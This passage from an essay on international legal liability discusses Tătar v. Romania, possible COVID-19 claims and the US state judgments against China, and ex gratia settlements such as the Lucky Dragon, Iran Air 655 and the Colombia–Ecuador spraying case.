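Hungary never sought a judgment against Romania, but two people in Baia Mare won one. Vasile Tătar and his son Paul lived 100 metres from Aurul's extraction plant. Vasile had complained to the town hall, the environment ministry and the president, among others, without success. In July 2000 he and Paul applied to the European Court of Human Rights, where individuals can bring cases against states that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights.

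In January 2009 the court unanimously found that Romania had violated the applicants' right to private and family life, as ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009) reported. Romania had failed to properly assess the mine's risks or take suitable measures to protect people living nearby. According to the Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania*, it had also denied the public access to the conclusions of important studies. After the spill, the authorities had issued new permits that let the company keep storing chemicals in the reservoir whose dam had failed.

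The Tătars received no damages, because they could not prove that the cyanide had caused Paul's asthma or made it worse. His symptoms began in 1996, three years before Aurul started production, and a doctor had advised him to stop smoking. Studies had found that cyanide could irritate the airways, but nobody could say what dose would cause a disease like his.

Hungary would have been in a much better position than the Tătars to prove causation, because its scientists had followed the cyanide down the river and collected the dead fish. It would have had to prove much the same things about the Romanian authorities' conduct as the Tătars did, and they succeeded. The comparison isn't exact, since a human rights court applies different rules from an arbitral tribunal, and the judgment came nearly eight years after Hungary had chosen to sue Aurul. Still, it suggests that something other than weak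 evidence kept Hungary from claiming against Romania.

### Why Hungary may have spared Romania

Romania's poverty is one possible reason. Schwabach stresses that the country lacked the administration to protect its rivers or make foreign investors do so, and that many people in the north were desperately poor. This could have helped Romania legally, since what due diligence requires depends partly on a state's means. But Schwabach thought that a higher and better-built dam would have cost relatively little, and it would have cost nothing to refuse a permit.

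Romania could probably have paid despite its poverty. The claim came to about 0.3 per cent of its annual output, a painful sum but one that a government could have paid in instalments. Unlike Aurul, Romania was also certain to still exist in 2006. By leaving Romania out of its claim, Hungary gave up the only defendant that could not sell its assets and disappear.

The two countries' bids to join the European Union probably mattered more. Both were still negotiating at the end of 2001. Hungary had finished its talks on environmental policy and Romania had not, so Romania still had to convince the EU that it would adopt the bloc's environmental rules. Hungary could therefore expect stricter control of Romanian mines without suing anyone, and a legal battle would have helped neither country much.

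But Romania's EU candidacy could equally have been a reason to claim. A country that wants to join the EU can hardly ignore an arbitration award, and from 2004 Hungary was a member with a vote on Romania's entry in 2007. Few claimants have that much influence over the other side. The candidacy helps to explain why Hungary felt it could do without a claim, but it would not have made a claim hopeless.

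Fear of setting a precedent may have held back Britain and the Rhine states, but it explains Hungary's case less well. Most of Hungary's rivers flow in from other countries, so it stood to gain from a strict ruling on what upstream states must do. Such a ruling still carried some risk, since Hungary's own industry could pollute the Danube, as an alumina plant did with red sludge in 2010. Hungary had also been willing to use international courts. It had taken a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube to the International Court of Justice, which held in 1997 that both countries had acted unlawfully. That result may have made Hungary less willing to bring another case.

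Hungary also needed Romania's help to prevent another spill. In 2000 the Romanian environment minister said 41 of the country's mines were in dangerous condition. On 16 March, within seven weeks of the accident, the two governments signed a protocol on preventing pollution. Experts from the affected countries were due to start talks on a wider agreement for the Tisza in December 2001, the month of the first hearing in Budapest.

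That dependence has lasted. Pál Réthy of the interior ministry told a Hungarian parliamentary subcommittee that the country deals with pollution from upstream mainly through joint commissions with each neighbour (Országgyűlés, *Jegyzőkönyv* [minutes], 2023). Hungarian officials cannot enter the other country uninvited, he said, and can use only the measurements that the authorities there pass on. He cited a 2015 study that listed 205 ponds of mining waste in Romania, dozens of them on rivers that flow into Hungary. If a dam at one of those ponds fails, Hungary will want early warning from the same Romanian officials whose work an arbitration would have judged.

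## COVID-19: claims threatened against China and one American judgment

COVID-19 did far more damage across borders than any of the accidents described so far. Doctors identified the first known cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated that the pandemic had caused about 14.9 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. Politicians in several countries said that China should pay, but by December 2026 no government had publicly filed an interstate claim. Two American states, Missouri and Mississippi, have won judgments against China in US courts, but those are civil claims under American law and concern masks and gloves, not the spread of the virus.

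### Calls for China to pay

In April 2020 the German newspaper *Bild* printed a bill to China for €149 billion. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about such demands on 27 April, he said the United States was considering a much larger sum but had not settled on an amount. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, put the losses of the G7 countries at £3.2 trillion and listed ten possible legal routes. In June 2021 Trump, by then out of office, said China should pay the world at least $10 trillion.

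Trump's 2020 remark was the closest a government came to demanding compensation, but his administration never made a formal claim. His second administration published the case for a laboratory leak on the White House website in April 2025, again without claiming compensation.

In April 2020 the Australian government made a much smaller demand, for an independent inquiry into the outbreak. The Chinese ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef, and in May China put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said that Australia had been selling the barley too cheaply, which it had been investigating since 2018, so the call for an inquiry may not have been the only reason for the duties. But restrictions on other Australian goods followed, and any government considering a claim for trillions could see that even requesting an inquiry might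 damage its trade with China.

China rejected the idea of compensation. In April 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, asked whether anyone had made the United States pay for the 2009 flu pandemic or for AIDS, which American doctors first reported. In May the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the lawsuits against China had no basis in fact, law or international precedent.

Geng's comparison is a good argument against the idea that a country owes money simply because an outbreak began there. It would also have worried other governments, much as acid rain had worried Britain after Chernobyl, because the next new disease could appear in any country. But it does not address the more specific charge that China gave other countries too little information and gave it too late.

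### Was China's notice late?

Other governments had a firmer legal basis for this complaint than they had after Chernobyl, when no treaty required the Soviet Union to warn them. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind nearly every country, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event on its territory may be an international health emergency. It must then keep sending accurate and sufficiently detailed information. Governments agreed to these rules after China was slow to report SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease.

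On 31 December 2019 Wuhan's health authority published a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO staff found it online and asked China for confirmation on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January. A lawyer for China could argue that this was prompt, because the local authority had alerted hospitals only on 30 December and nobody yet knew what the disease was.

China's conduct in January 2020 is harder to defend. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome by about 2 January, but none published it until 11 January, when one team did so without official permission. Officials said in mid-January that they had no clear evidence of transmission between people, and confirmed such transmission only on 20 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO found in January 2021 that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020.

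China maintains that it met its duties. In a complaint later filed in Wuhan, Chinese institutions said that China "promptly reported the situation" as soon as it had identified the cases, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*. An American intelligence report from 2020 found that local officials had hidden information from Beijing. Even if they did, that would not excuse China in an interstate claim, because international law treats the conduct of local authorities as the state's own.

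### The WHO constitution as a way to court

The Health Regulations provide for arbitration only between states that have accepted it. China has not, and it has not accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction either. In April 2020, the lawyer Peter Tzeng proposed another way to bring a case against China before the ICJ, on the blog EJIL: Talk!. Article 75 of the WHO's constitution sends disputes about the constitution's "interpretation or application" to the ICJ if negotiation or the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, cannot settle them. As a WHO member, China has accepted this article.

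A claimant would therefore have to show that late notice breached the WHO constitution. Article 64 requires members to supply epidemiological reports in the manner the World Health Assembly decides. The Assembly adopted the International Health Regulations, so a government that breaks their reporting rules arguably breaches Article 64 as well.

One weakness in this argument is that governments gave the Health Regulations their own dispute procedure and made arbitration optional. If every breach of the Regulations also breached the WHO constitution, states could use Article 75 to bypass that procedure, and the choice to make arbitration optional would be almost meaningless. China could also argue that Article 64 covers routine statistics, not emergency warnings.

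The ICJ has read Article 75 fairly strictly. In 2006 it rejected the Democratic Republic of the Congo's attempt to use the article against Rwanda, because Congo had not shown that the two countries disagreed about the WHO constitution or that it had tried negotiation or the World Health Assembly. A government suing China would first have to raise the constitutional point openly, and so face a long diplomatic quarrel before it knew whether the court could hear its case.

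The Assembly could instead seek a non-binding advisory opinion without China's consent, if a majority of governments voted for the request. Even if a claimant won a binding judgment, China could veto its enforcement in the Security Council. The United States gave up this route when its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026.

### What the virus's origin would change

Two explanations of the pandemic's origin would support different claims. If the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the case would resemble Chernobyl, in that an accident at a state institution may have caused the whole pandemic. The claimant would still have to prove that the escape happened and that poor safety caused it. If the virus instead passed from animals to people through the wildlife trade, the claimant would have to argue that China had regulated that trade carelessly even though SARS had shown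 the danger.

Nobody has settled whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on the virus's origins said that most of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not provided the genetic sequences from early patients and the laboratory safety records it had requested from China. The CIA had said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely.

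China's refusal might help a claimant a little, as Albania's control of the evidence helped Britain in the Corfu Channel case. But in that case the ICJ required inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt. An inference of a laboratory accident could not meet that test while many scientists think the virus came from animals.

A claim over late notice avoids this problem. The Health Regulations require a government to share information about an unusual outbreak "irrespective of origin or source", so a court could find a breach without deciding where the virus came from. The claim would be smaller, however, because it would cover only the losses that earlier notice would have prevented. The same limit would have applied to a claim over late notice after Chernobyl.

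Even that smaller loss would be hard to prove. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the independent panel later called February a lost month because so many governments waited to act. China could argue that those governments would have used a warning in early January no better. Taiwan is a partial counterexample, since it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. A claimant that had reacted as quickly could make a respectable case for some of its losses, but most governments reacted more slowly.

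Researchers at the University of Southampton estimated in 2020 that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its control measures one week earlier. That figure measures the effect of acting late inside China. It does not show what other countries would have done with earlier notice, which is the issue in a complaint about notice.

### A treaty without compensation

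As after Chernobyl, governments negotiated rules for the next disaster. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement covers areas such as surveillance, laboratory safety and access to vaccines, but gives no state a right to compensation from the country where an outbreak began. An article on "liability and compensation management" in an earlier draft was about injuries from pandemic vaccines. Parties can take disputes to arbitration only if both sides agree. The agreement cannot take effect until governments adopt an annex on sharing pathogen samples and 60 states ratify it.

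A sensible reason to keep liability out of such a treaty is that a government that expects to pay compensation may hide an outbreak for longer. When South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries responded with travel bans, which discourage prompt reporting even without liability. Making states liable only for late notice would, in theory, reward speed, but in practice it would give officials who were already a few days late a new reason to say nothing.

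### Missouri's lawsuit over masks

Missouri is a US state, so it cannot bring a claim as one country against another. On 21 April 2020 it sued nine Chinese defendants in a US federal court, including the People's Republic, the Communist Party, the governments of Hubei province and Wuhan, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. China called the suit "very absurd", according to Fortune (2025). Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* lists Missouri's four claims. In the three about the virus, Missouri alleged that the defendants had created a public nuisance, carried on an abnormally dangerous activity and allowed the disease to spread. In the fourth, it alleged that they had hoarded protective equipment such as masks.

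The district court dismissed all four in July 2022 because of state immunity. In 2024 an appeals court agreed about the first three but revived the fourth under an exception for commercial activity. The judges reasoned that a private trader can also buy up masks, and that Missouri had sufficiently alleged a direct effect in the United States. A Bonn court had similarly classed the Soviet power industry as a business. Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Covid Lawsuits Against China* explains that members of Congress also proposed an exception to immunity for COVID-19. Congress did not enact one.

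So the part of the suit that resembled a claim for transboundary harm had failed. Shortly before the trial, Missouri changed the legal basis of the hoarding claim from civil wrongs to antitrust law. This avoided an argument over whether Missouri's law on civil wrongs applied to events in China, and it allowed the court to triple the damages.

None of the nine defendants appeared, and on 7 March 2025 Judge Stephen Limbaugh entered a default judgment holding all of them liable (*Missouri v PRC*, 2025). He accepted the state's uncontradicted evidence that China had suppressed information about the virus so that it could buy equipment before others knew they needed it. He also accepted an expert's estimate that Missouri had lost, or would lose, $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051. He added the $122,941,819 that the state had overspent on equipment and tripled the total to $24,488,825,457.

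The judgment is a poor guide to how a contested case would have ended. The Transnational Litigation Blog points out that the court did not discuss causation. Missouri was among the last American states to tell people to stay at home, and it would be very difficult to separate the effect of the mask shortage on tax receipts in, say, 2045 from everything else that affected the economy. The court also treated the nine defendants as one, although nothing showed that one of them, a virology institute, had controlled mask exports. The lawyer Ted Folkman asked whether Americans would want to be sued abroad because their government had put its own people first for vaccines.

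Mississippi has also won a default judgment, for more than $25 billion, against five of the defendants in Missouri's case. A federal court in Mississippi entered it on 14 November 2025, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). Actual damages accounted for just over $4 billion, and a penalty of $1,000 for each of 20,836,254 masks, gloves and other items added about $20.8 billion. Mississippi dropped its claim against the Chinese Academy of Sciences when the academy hired a lawyer.

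### Trying to collect

Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, asked the US State Department in November 2025 to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants. Her office's *Attorney General Hanaway Advances Toward Securing Missouri’s Historic $24 Billion Judgment* describes it as a judgment against China for "unleashing and worsening" the pandemic, but the courts had thrown out the claims about unleashing it. Once delivery is confirmed, Hanaway plans to ask the court for permission to seize Chinese-owned assets.

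Winning permission would not help her much. Under American law, a foreign state's property is immune from seizure unless the state used it for the commercial activity behind the claim, here hoarding masks. The Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that no asset would qualify. Missouri also cannot take farmland or a company just because the owner is Chinese, since the property must belong to one of the defendants.

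The Wuhan institute and the Academy of Sciences have weaker protection because the law treats them as separate from the state. But Missouri left both off its list in November 2025. It had served them with the original lawsuit by email, which Chinese law does not allow private parties to do.

China has maintained that it will not pay. The Hutch Post reported that a spokesman for its Washington embassy said the pandemic response involved "acts of national sovereignty" beyond the reach of US courts, and that China would "retaliate if necessary". But on 31 August 2026 Hubei and the Academy of Sciences went to the court after all and asked it to set the judgment aside. They argued that the court had no power to hear the case, that the judgment interfered with foreign policy, and that Missouri had not shown that any defendant broke a contract to ship equipment to the United States. Missouri replied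 that the challenge came too late. The fullest account of this dispute is *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026), published by Epoch Times, an outlet strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and there is no sign that Missouri has collected any money.

### The countersuit in Wuhan

On 30 April 2025, less than two months after the Missouri judgment, the Wuhan city government, the Institute of Virology and the Academy of Sciences sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court. They also sued two former Missouri attorneys general, Andrew Bailey and Eric Schmitt, who is now a US senator. The plaintiffs say false claims about a cover-up and hoarding damaged their reputations and the city's economy. Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that the court announced on 3 November 2026 that it had formally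 accepted the case, with Hanaway now among the defendants. The plaintiffs want an apology and 356.44 billion yuan (about $53 billion), more than twice what Missouri won.

Missouri should have a good immunity defence. China's law lifts a foreign state's immunity for this kind of injury only if the act took place in China, and Missouri made its accusations in the United States. But the law also lets Chinese courts give a foreign state less immunity when that state's courts have done the same to China. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, immunity is unlikely to stop the suit, given the politics. A judgment would be hard to collect, since Missouri probably owns nothing in China.

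The countersuit would matter more if Missouri managed to seize Chinese government property. China could then lift the protection of American property in China, and a defamation judgment would give it a debt to collect. It could seize other American property as well as Missouri's, because the United States is responsible under international law for what Missouri does.

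## Payments made without admitting liability

A government can pay compensation without admitting liability, though China denies owing Missouri anything and Missouri has collected nothing. In 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million after fallout from a nuclear test injured fishermen, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the families of Iranians killed when its navy shot down an airliner. Colombia paid Ecuador $15 million in 2013 over herbicide spraying near their border. Neither the United States nor Colombia admitted fault. Iran and Ecuador sued first but Japan never went to court, so comparing the cases gives some idea of what a lawsuit adds.

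### How an ex gratia payment works

Governments usually arrange an ex gratia payment through an exchange of notes or a short agreement. The paying government expresses regret, offers a fixed sum, and either denies that it has a legal duty to pay or leaves the question open. The recipient can accept the money on those terms without agreeing that there was no duty.

In return for the payment, the recipient government gives a release, a promise to make no further claims over the same events. A government can give up its own claim, but the payer will often want the release to cover citizens' claims too, though those citizens have rarely taken part in the talks. The two governments also agree on who distributes the money. If the recipient government does, it can decide who counts as a victim. A payer that distrusts that government may insist on an intermediary.

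A state that pays without admitting liability knows how much it will pay and avoids a ruling that the next claimant could use. Avoiding a ruling matters most to a state that plans to continue the same activity. The recipient does not have to go to court, prove a breach of international law or accuse an ally of one. Lehto (2019), writing as special rapporteur of the International Law Commission, adds in *Second report on protection of the environment in relation to armed conflicts* that such payments may be available even where the harmful act was lawful. Companies also make such payments, as Sandoz did voluntarily after the Rhine spill.

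### The Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, and fallout landed on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 men on board developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Other boats brought in contaminated tuna, customers stopped buying fish, and prices fell.

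The American embassy in Tokyo first offered $150,000. Japan's foreign ministry replied that the damage came to slightly over $7 million. According to the State Department memorandum *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident* (Drumright, 1954), only about $800,000 of this was direct damage. The rest was lost profits, depressed prices and government spending. Lost sales of this kind were also the weakest grounds for compensation among the European losses from Chernobyl.

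The ambassador, John Allison, considered the problem "primarily political and not legal" and asked for authority to settle for $500,000 to $1 million. In June 1954 the State Department proposed taking up to $1 million from foreign aid funds, arguing that this was important to US security. Japan was a new ally, and the test had caused a lot of anger there.

Japan's foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, thought that $1 million would not satisfy the Japanese public. According to a State Department record of the talks, Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary for the region, wanted to be fair without setting unfortunate precedents. He said that a legal inquiry, which he hoped to avoid, might be necessary if the two sides could not agree on a final settlement. His concern about precedents is understandable, since the United States kept testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific until 1962.

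By November American officials had cleared a payment of up to $2 million. A new Japanese government took office in December without a majority in parliament and promised elections for March. *Bikini Compensation* (Robertson, 1954), a memorandum of 29 December, argued that such a government would settle only on terms that helped it politically, so the United States was unlikely to settle for less than $2 million. The ambassador wanted to announce the deal at New Year, when people in Japan traditionally settle their accounts. Washington approved the sum on the day of the memorandum.

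The two sides had also been negotiating the wording. The American draft called the payment an "act of grace". According to a telegram that the State Department received on 27 December, Japan accepted the idea and the language about legal liability, but asked to use the Latin "ex gratia" instead because of what the English phrase implied when translated into Japanese.

The governments exchanged notes on 4 January 1955, ten months after the test. *Compensation to the Japanese Government* (McCool, 1956), a paper of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reproduces them in full. The United States offered $2 million "without reference to the question of legal liability". The money was to include a consolation payment for each of the fishermen and the cost of their medical care, but Japan could distribute the rest at its "sole discretion". Japan accepted the money in full settlement of all claims that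 it and its nationals had arising from the 1954 tests.

The sum was 13 times the opening offer and more than double the direct damage, but less than a third of Japan's estimate. The Japanese authorities needed about 15 meetings to divide it. At least three quarters went to the tuna trade. The fishermen received an average of about $5,500 each, which together made up 6 to 8 per cent of the total.

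Japan did not accept the general jurisdiction of the ICJ until 1958, so without this deal it would have had nowhere to take a claim. Its only realistic source of money was American goodwill. Marshall Islanders who had also been under the fallout could count on much less goodwill. The United States administered their islands, so they had no government of their own to negotiate for them. Congress did not vote them a payment until 1964, when 82 people shared about $0.9 million.

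### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian Airbus for a fighter jet and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. A Pentagon inquiry found a series of human errors. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Iran Air Flight 655* (2020), the UN's civil aviation agency also faulted the United States because none of its warships in the area could listen to civilian air traffic control.

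President Ronald Reagan soon promised payments to the families on humanitarian grounds, but the United States had not named a sum when Iran sued it at the ICJ on 17 May 1989. Iran argued that the United States had broken two aviation treaties. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Asks World Court Order on Jet* (1989) reported that Iran wanted compensation for itself as well as for the families, in an amount for the Court to decide.

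In July 1989 the United States gave its first figures, offering $250,000 for each victim on the Iranian jet who had worked full time and $100,000 for each of the others. Richard Boucher, a State Department spokesman, said international law did not require the United States to pay anything (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet*, 1989). The two countries had no diplomatic relations, and the United States would pay Iranian families only if Iran agreed to an "appropriate intermediary". Boucher complained that Iran had ignored repeated requests for information about the families. A senior official said the amounts were not negotiable and that relatives could accept them or sue for more (NZPA-Reuter, *Crash compo. offered*).

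Iran continued with its case, and in March 1991 the United States filed preliminary objections, which are arguments that the Court should not hear a case. Iran answered in September 1992. In August 1994 the two governments told the Court they were negotiating and asked it to postpone the hearings indefinitely, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). They settled on 9 February 1996, before the judges had decided whether they had jurisdiction.

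In the *Settlement Agreement* published by the International Court of Justice, the United States recognised the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed deep regret. The two governments agreed that the settlement would not be a legal precedent, but the main text does not contain the words "ex gratia" or an express denial of liability. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. The other $70 million concerned banking disputes before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries had set up in 1981.

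Neither government wanted to act first, so they planned a single meeting in The Hague where everything would happen at once. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) sets out the plan. The United States would pay and show Iran the bank's confirmation, Iran would give up its cases, and the ICJ and the tribunal would issue their orders.

The United States and Iran disagreed about what the money was for even after the deal. Briscoe wrote in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, an Associated Press report, that the State Department promised none of the money would go to the Iranian government. Iran's official news agency described the whole sum as a payment to Iran and said that $30 million of it was for the lost aircraft, which American officials denied. The tribunal's three Iranian members partly sided with their government. They noted on the award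 that the "greater part" of the $131.8 million was evidently for the ICJ case, although the $61.8 million for the families was less than half. Such ambiguity can be useful because each government can present the same deal in its own way at home.

After inflation, the settlement gave the families only slightly more than the 1989 offer. Each wage-earner's family was to get $300,000 and every other family $150,000. Those rates produce exactly $61.8 million if 164 of the 248 victims were wage-earners. The 1989 rates would have given the same families $49.4 million, but American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between the offer and the settlement.

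| | US offer, July 1989 | Settlement, February 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Each wage-earner | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Each other victim | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 164 wage-earners and 84 others | $49.4 million | $61.8 million |
| The same total in 1996 prices | about $61.5 million | $61.8 million |

The comparison assumes that American officials in 1989 would have classified the victims the same way. If so, the families together received the same real value as the original offer, but more than six years later and without interest. Wage-earners' families received slightly less in real terms than they were first offered, while the other families received more. Iran may have gained more, if its account of the $30 million is right.

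### Herbicide on the Ecuadorian border

Between 2000 and 2007 Colombia sprayed coca, the plant used to make cocaine, from aircraft near its border with Ecuador. The spray contained the weedkiller glyphosate. Ecuadorian farmers blamed the spray for ruined crops, dead animals and illness. On 31 March 2008 Ecuador sued Colombia at the ICJ, which could hear the case because Colombia had accepted its jurisdiction in a regional treaty, the 1948 Pact of Bogotá.

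Colombia denied throughout that there was anything to compensate. In an open letter, the human rights group FIAN Ecuador quoted Colombia's foreign ministry as saying that the country would not compensate anyone because glyphosate did no harm. The Court scheduled the hearings to open on 30 September 2013. On 9 September the two governments signed an agreement for Colombia to pay Ecuador $15 million, and Ecuador withdrew the case three days later. According to de Rivaz (2013), in *Colombia pays Ecuador $15 million for damages from aerial spraying*, Colombia had already paid by then.

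Colombia's defence ministry called the money a "financial contribution" to social and economic development in the border areas, according to Colombia Reports. The Court's order closing the case, *Aerial Herbicide Spraying (Ecuador v. Colombia)* (2013), describes the limits on spraying but does not mention the payment. The governments did not publish the terms at first, but IPS obtained a copy and reported them in *Ecuador-Colombia Settlement Won't End Spraying* (2013).

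Colombia agreed not to spray within ten kilometres of the border for a year. If a joint commission then found that no herbicide had drifted into Ecuador, the no-spray strip would shrink to five kilometres, and a year later to two. Colombia also had to give Ecuador ten days' notice of where and when it would spray near the border, and both governments promised to handle residents' complaints quickly. Ecuador's foreign minister, Ricardo Patiño, said that the deal achieved much more than a judgment could have, because courts hesitate to impose such detailed duties on a sovereign state. He had to defend the deal, but it is plausible that a court would have hesitated to require the ten days' notice.

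The farmers' federation, FORCCOFES (2013), was less pleased; it wanted reparation and a ban on aerial spraying at or near the border. Its head, Daniel Alarcón, told IPS that the agreement had left the farmers "high and dry" because it was between governments. The $15 million came to about $1,000 for each of the roughly 15,000 families the federation counted in the area, but the governments intended it for investment in the region, not for individual victims.

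The hearings would have tested evidence that was awkward for Colombia. According to IPS, the spray mixture contained 44 per cent glyphosate, while the label on Monsanto's version of the weedkiller set a maximum of 29 per cent. Two Colombian economists had also found a link between spraying and miscarriages. It is hard to say whether such findings would have convinced the judges, because the farmers lived across the border from the spraying and Ecuador would have had to show how much of the herbicide reached them.

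A year later the joint commission decided that the strip could be cut to five kilometres (Gillin, 2014, *Colombia can fumigate closer to Ecuador border*), as the farmers had feared. But in 2015 Colombia suspended aerial spraying with glyphosate nationwide because of concerns about cancer.

### What the lawsuits added

Iran's suit gave the United States a way to pay money it had promised but had no budget for. The US Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries* (1989) explains that the State Department's claims statute covered only that department's own activities, and the Pentagon's excluded combat. The Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court judgments, could also pay settlements, but only of pending or imminent lawsuits. Because Iran had sued, the government could use the fund and did not need Congress to vote the money, though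 Congress might have done so.

Iran and Ecuador could also offer to drop a pending case in return for payment. By settling, the United States avoided a possible ruling on its navy's conduct, and Colombia avoided one on its drug policy. Colombia had a recent reason to fear a judgment. In November 2012 the Court had awarded Nicaragua a large area of sea that Colombia claimed, and Colombia had withdrawn from the Pact of Bogotá within days. The withdrawal did not affect Ecuador's case, which was already before the judges.

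Colombia denied any harm for five years, then paid three weeks before the hearings, which suggests that the hearing date mattered. Relations had also improved. The two countries had broken off diplomatic ties in March 2008, after Colombia bombed a guerrilla camp inside Ecuador, but by December 2012 their presidents were holding joint cabinet meetings. Colombia would have had little reason to accept written limits on its spraying without the suit, but it might well have kept fighting the case if relations had stayed poor.

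There is no good evidence in either case that suing increased what individual victims received. The Iranian families got roughly the value of the 1989 offer, and the Ecuadorian farmers had no earlier offer to compare with what they received.

### A standing fund without liability

Governments took a similar approach to climate change, for which almost every country is responsible to some degree. Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement covers "loss and damage", the harm that countries cannot avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. Poor and low-lying countries wanted it in the treaty, while the United States and other rich countries feared claims. As a compromise, governments excluded liability and compensation in paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the agreement.

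In 2022 states agreed to set up a fund for loss and damage from climate change, again on the understanding that contributions would not imply liability. By late 2025 they had pledged a little under $800 million, less than half of what donors gave to enclose the ruined reactor at Chernobyl. The fund set aside $250 million for a start-up phase and opened its first call for proposals at the UN climate conference in November 2025.

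A year later the fund still had little money to offer. At the next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, rich and poor countries disagreed over how large and predictable the support should be (Hong, 2026, *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*). On 30 November 2026, *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (SEJ, 2026), a digest from an association of environmental journalists, reported that demand far exceeded the money available, pledges were scarce and countries hit by disasters were still waiting for support.

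An ex gratia payment usually releases the payer from further claims, but a country that receives a grant from this fund can still bring a claim against a donor under the general rules on state responsibility. This may be one reason pledges have been small, though governments also have trouble finding money for aid that promises them nothing in return. As with other voluntary payments, recipients cannot demand a particular sum, and nobody owes them an explanation if the fund runs out of money.

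### Do these payments replace liability?

Ex gratia payments can compensate victims when the law offers them almost nothing. Japan had no court to go to, but its fishermen were paid within a couple of years of the test. After an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the United States agreed in July to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries. *Legal Liability for Environmental Damage* (Payne, 2016) mentions this payment among the ways states compensate each other with or without admitting fault. No interstate claim against a powerful state has led to payment that quickly.

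Such schemes can also spare victims the hardest part of a claim, which is proving causation. In the 1980s the United States and the Marshall Islands agreed to set up a tribunal for victims of the nuclear tests. Lehto explains that anyone who had lived there at the relevant time and had one of the listed diseases could receive compensation without proving that radiation had caused the disease. Paul Tătar in Baia Mare and the Austrian woman who feared cancer after Chernobyl would have fared better under such a rule. But the tribunal awarded far more than its $150 million fund could ever pay, and many claimants died before receiving the full amount.

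But how quickly a state pays depends on how badly it wants the matter settled. In another of Lehto's examples, Britain agreed in 1993 to make an ex gratia payment towards cleaning up its nuclear test site at Maralinga in Australia, thirty years after the last tests there. The United States stopped spraying Agent Orange, a herbicide containing the poison dioxin, in Vietnam in 1971. Congress first authorised money for the damage in 2007, when the United States was seeking closer ties with Vietnam.

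The Soviet Union paid Canada for the crash of its satellite Cosmos 954 without admitting liability. It could have done the same after Chernobyl, but it chose not to, and nobody could make it. When a government sees no advantage in paying, victims without a legal claim get nothing, so such payments cannot replace liability in the cases where victims need it most.

Politics also determines how much is paid. Japan's estimate of its losses was available from the spring of 1954, and one of the fishermen died during the talks, but the American memoranda on raising the offer from $150,000 to $2 million deal mainly with Japanese public opinion and an approaching election. A court would at least have had to decide which losses counted, but it would probably have awarded the fishing industry less, because so much of Japan's claim was for lost sales.

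Lehto sees these payments as pragmatic measures that make a limited contribution where full liability is absent, not as a substitute for it. She describes them as complex, ranging from "an implicit recognition of fault" to a negotiated outcome. In her view, they shift attention from the legal violation to the injury. This helps victims who need money soon, but it doesn't show later claimants what the law requires. No judge has said what care a warship must take before firing at an aircraft it cannot identify, or how close to a border a state may spray poison.

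The law also affects the size of payments made without admitting liability. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* describes governments as bargaining in the shadow of the law, and argues that unclear rules give large emitters a stronger bargaining position. The same reasoning applies to Colombia, which paid when a judgment was close. A government that does not expect a ruling can offer less, or wait. Ex gratia payments may therefore work best when liability is a real possibility, and each settlement that avoids a ruling leaves the next claimant with less to bargain with.

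Victims have the strongest complaint about the releases, which vary widely in whose claims they cover. Japan gave up its nationals' claims along with its own, whereas the main text of the 1996 agreement releases the United States only from claims by Iran and its state bodies. Department of Justice lawyers had warned in 1989 that a family might still be able to sue in an American or foreign court after its government settled, and suggested having the families sign too. After Ecuador settled its own claims, some of its farmers kept suing DynCorp, the American contractor that flew the spray planes, in a Washington court.

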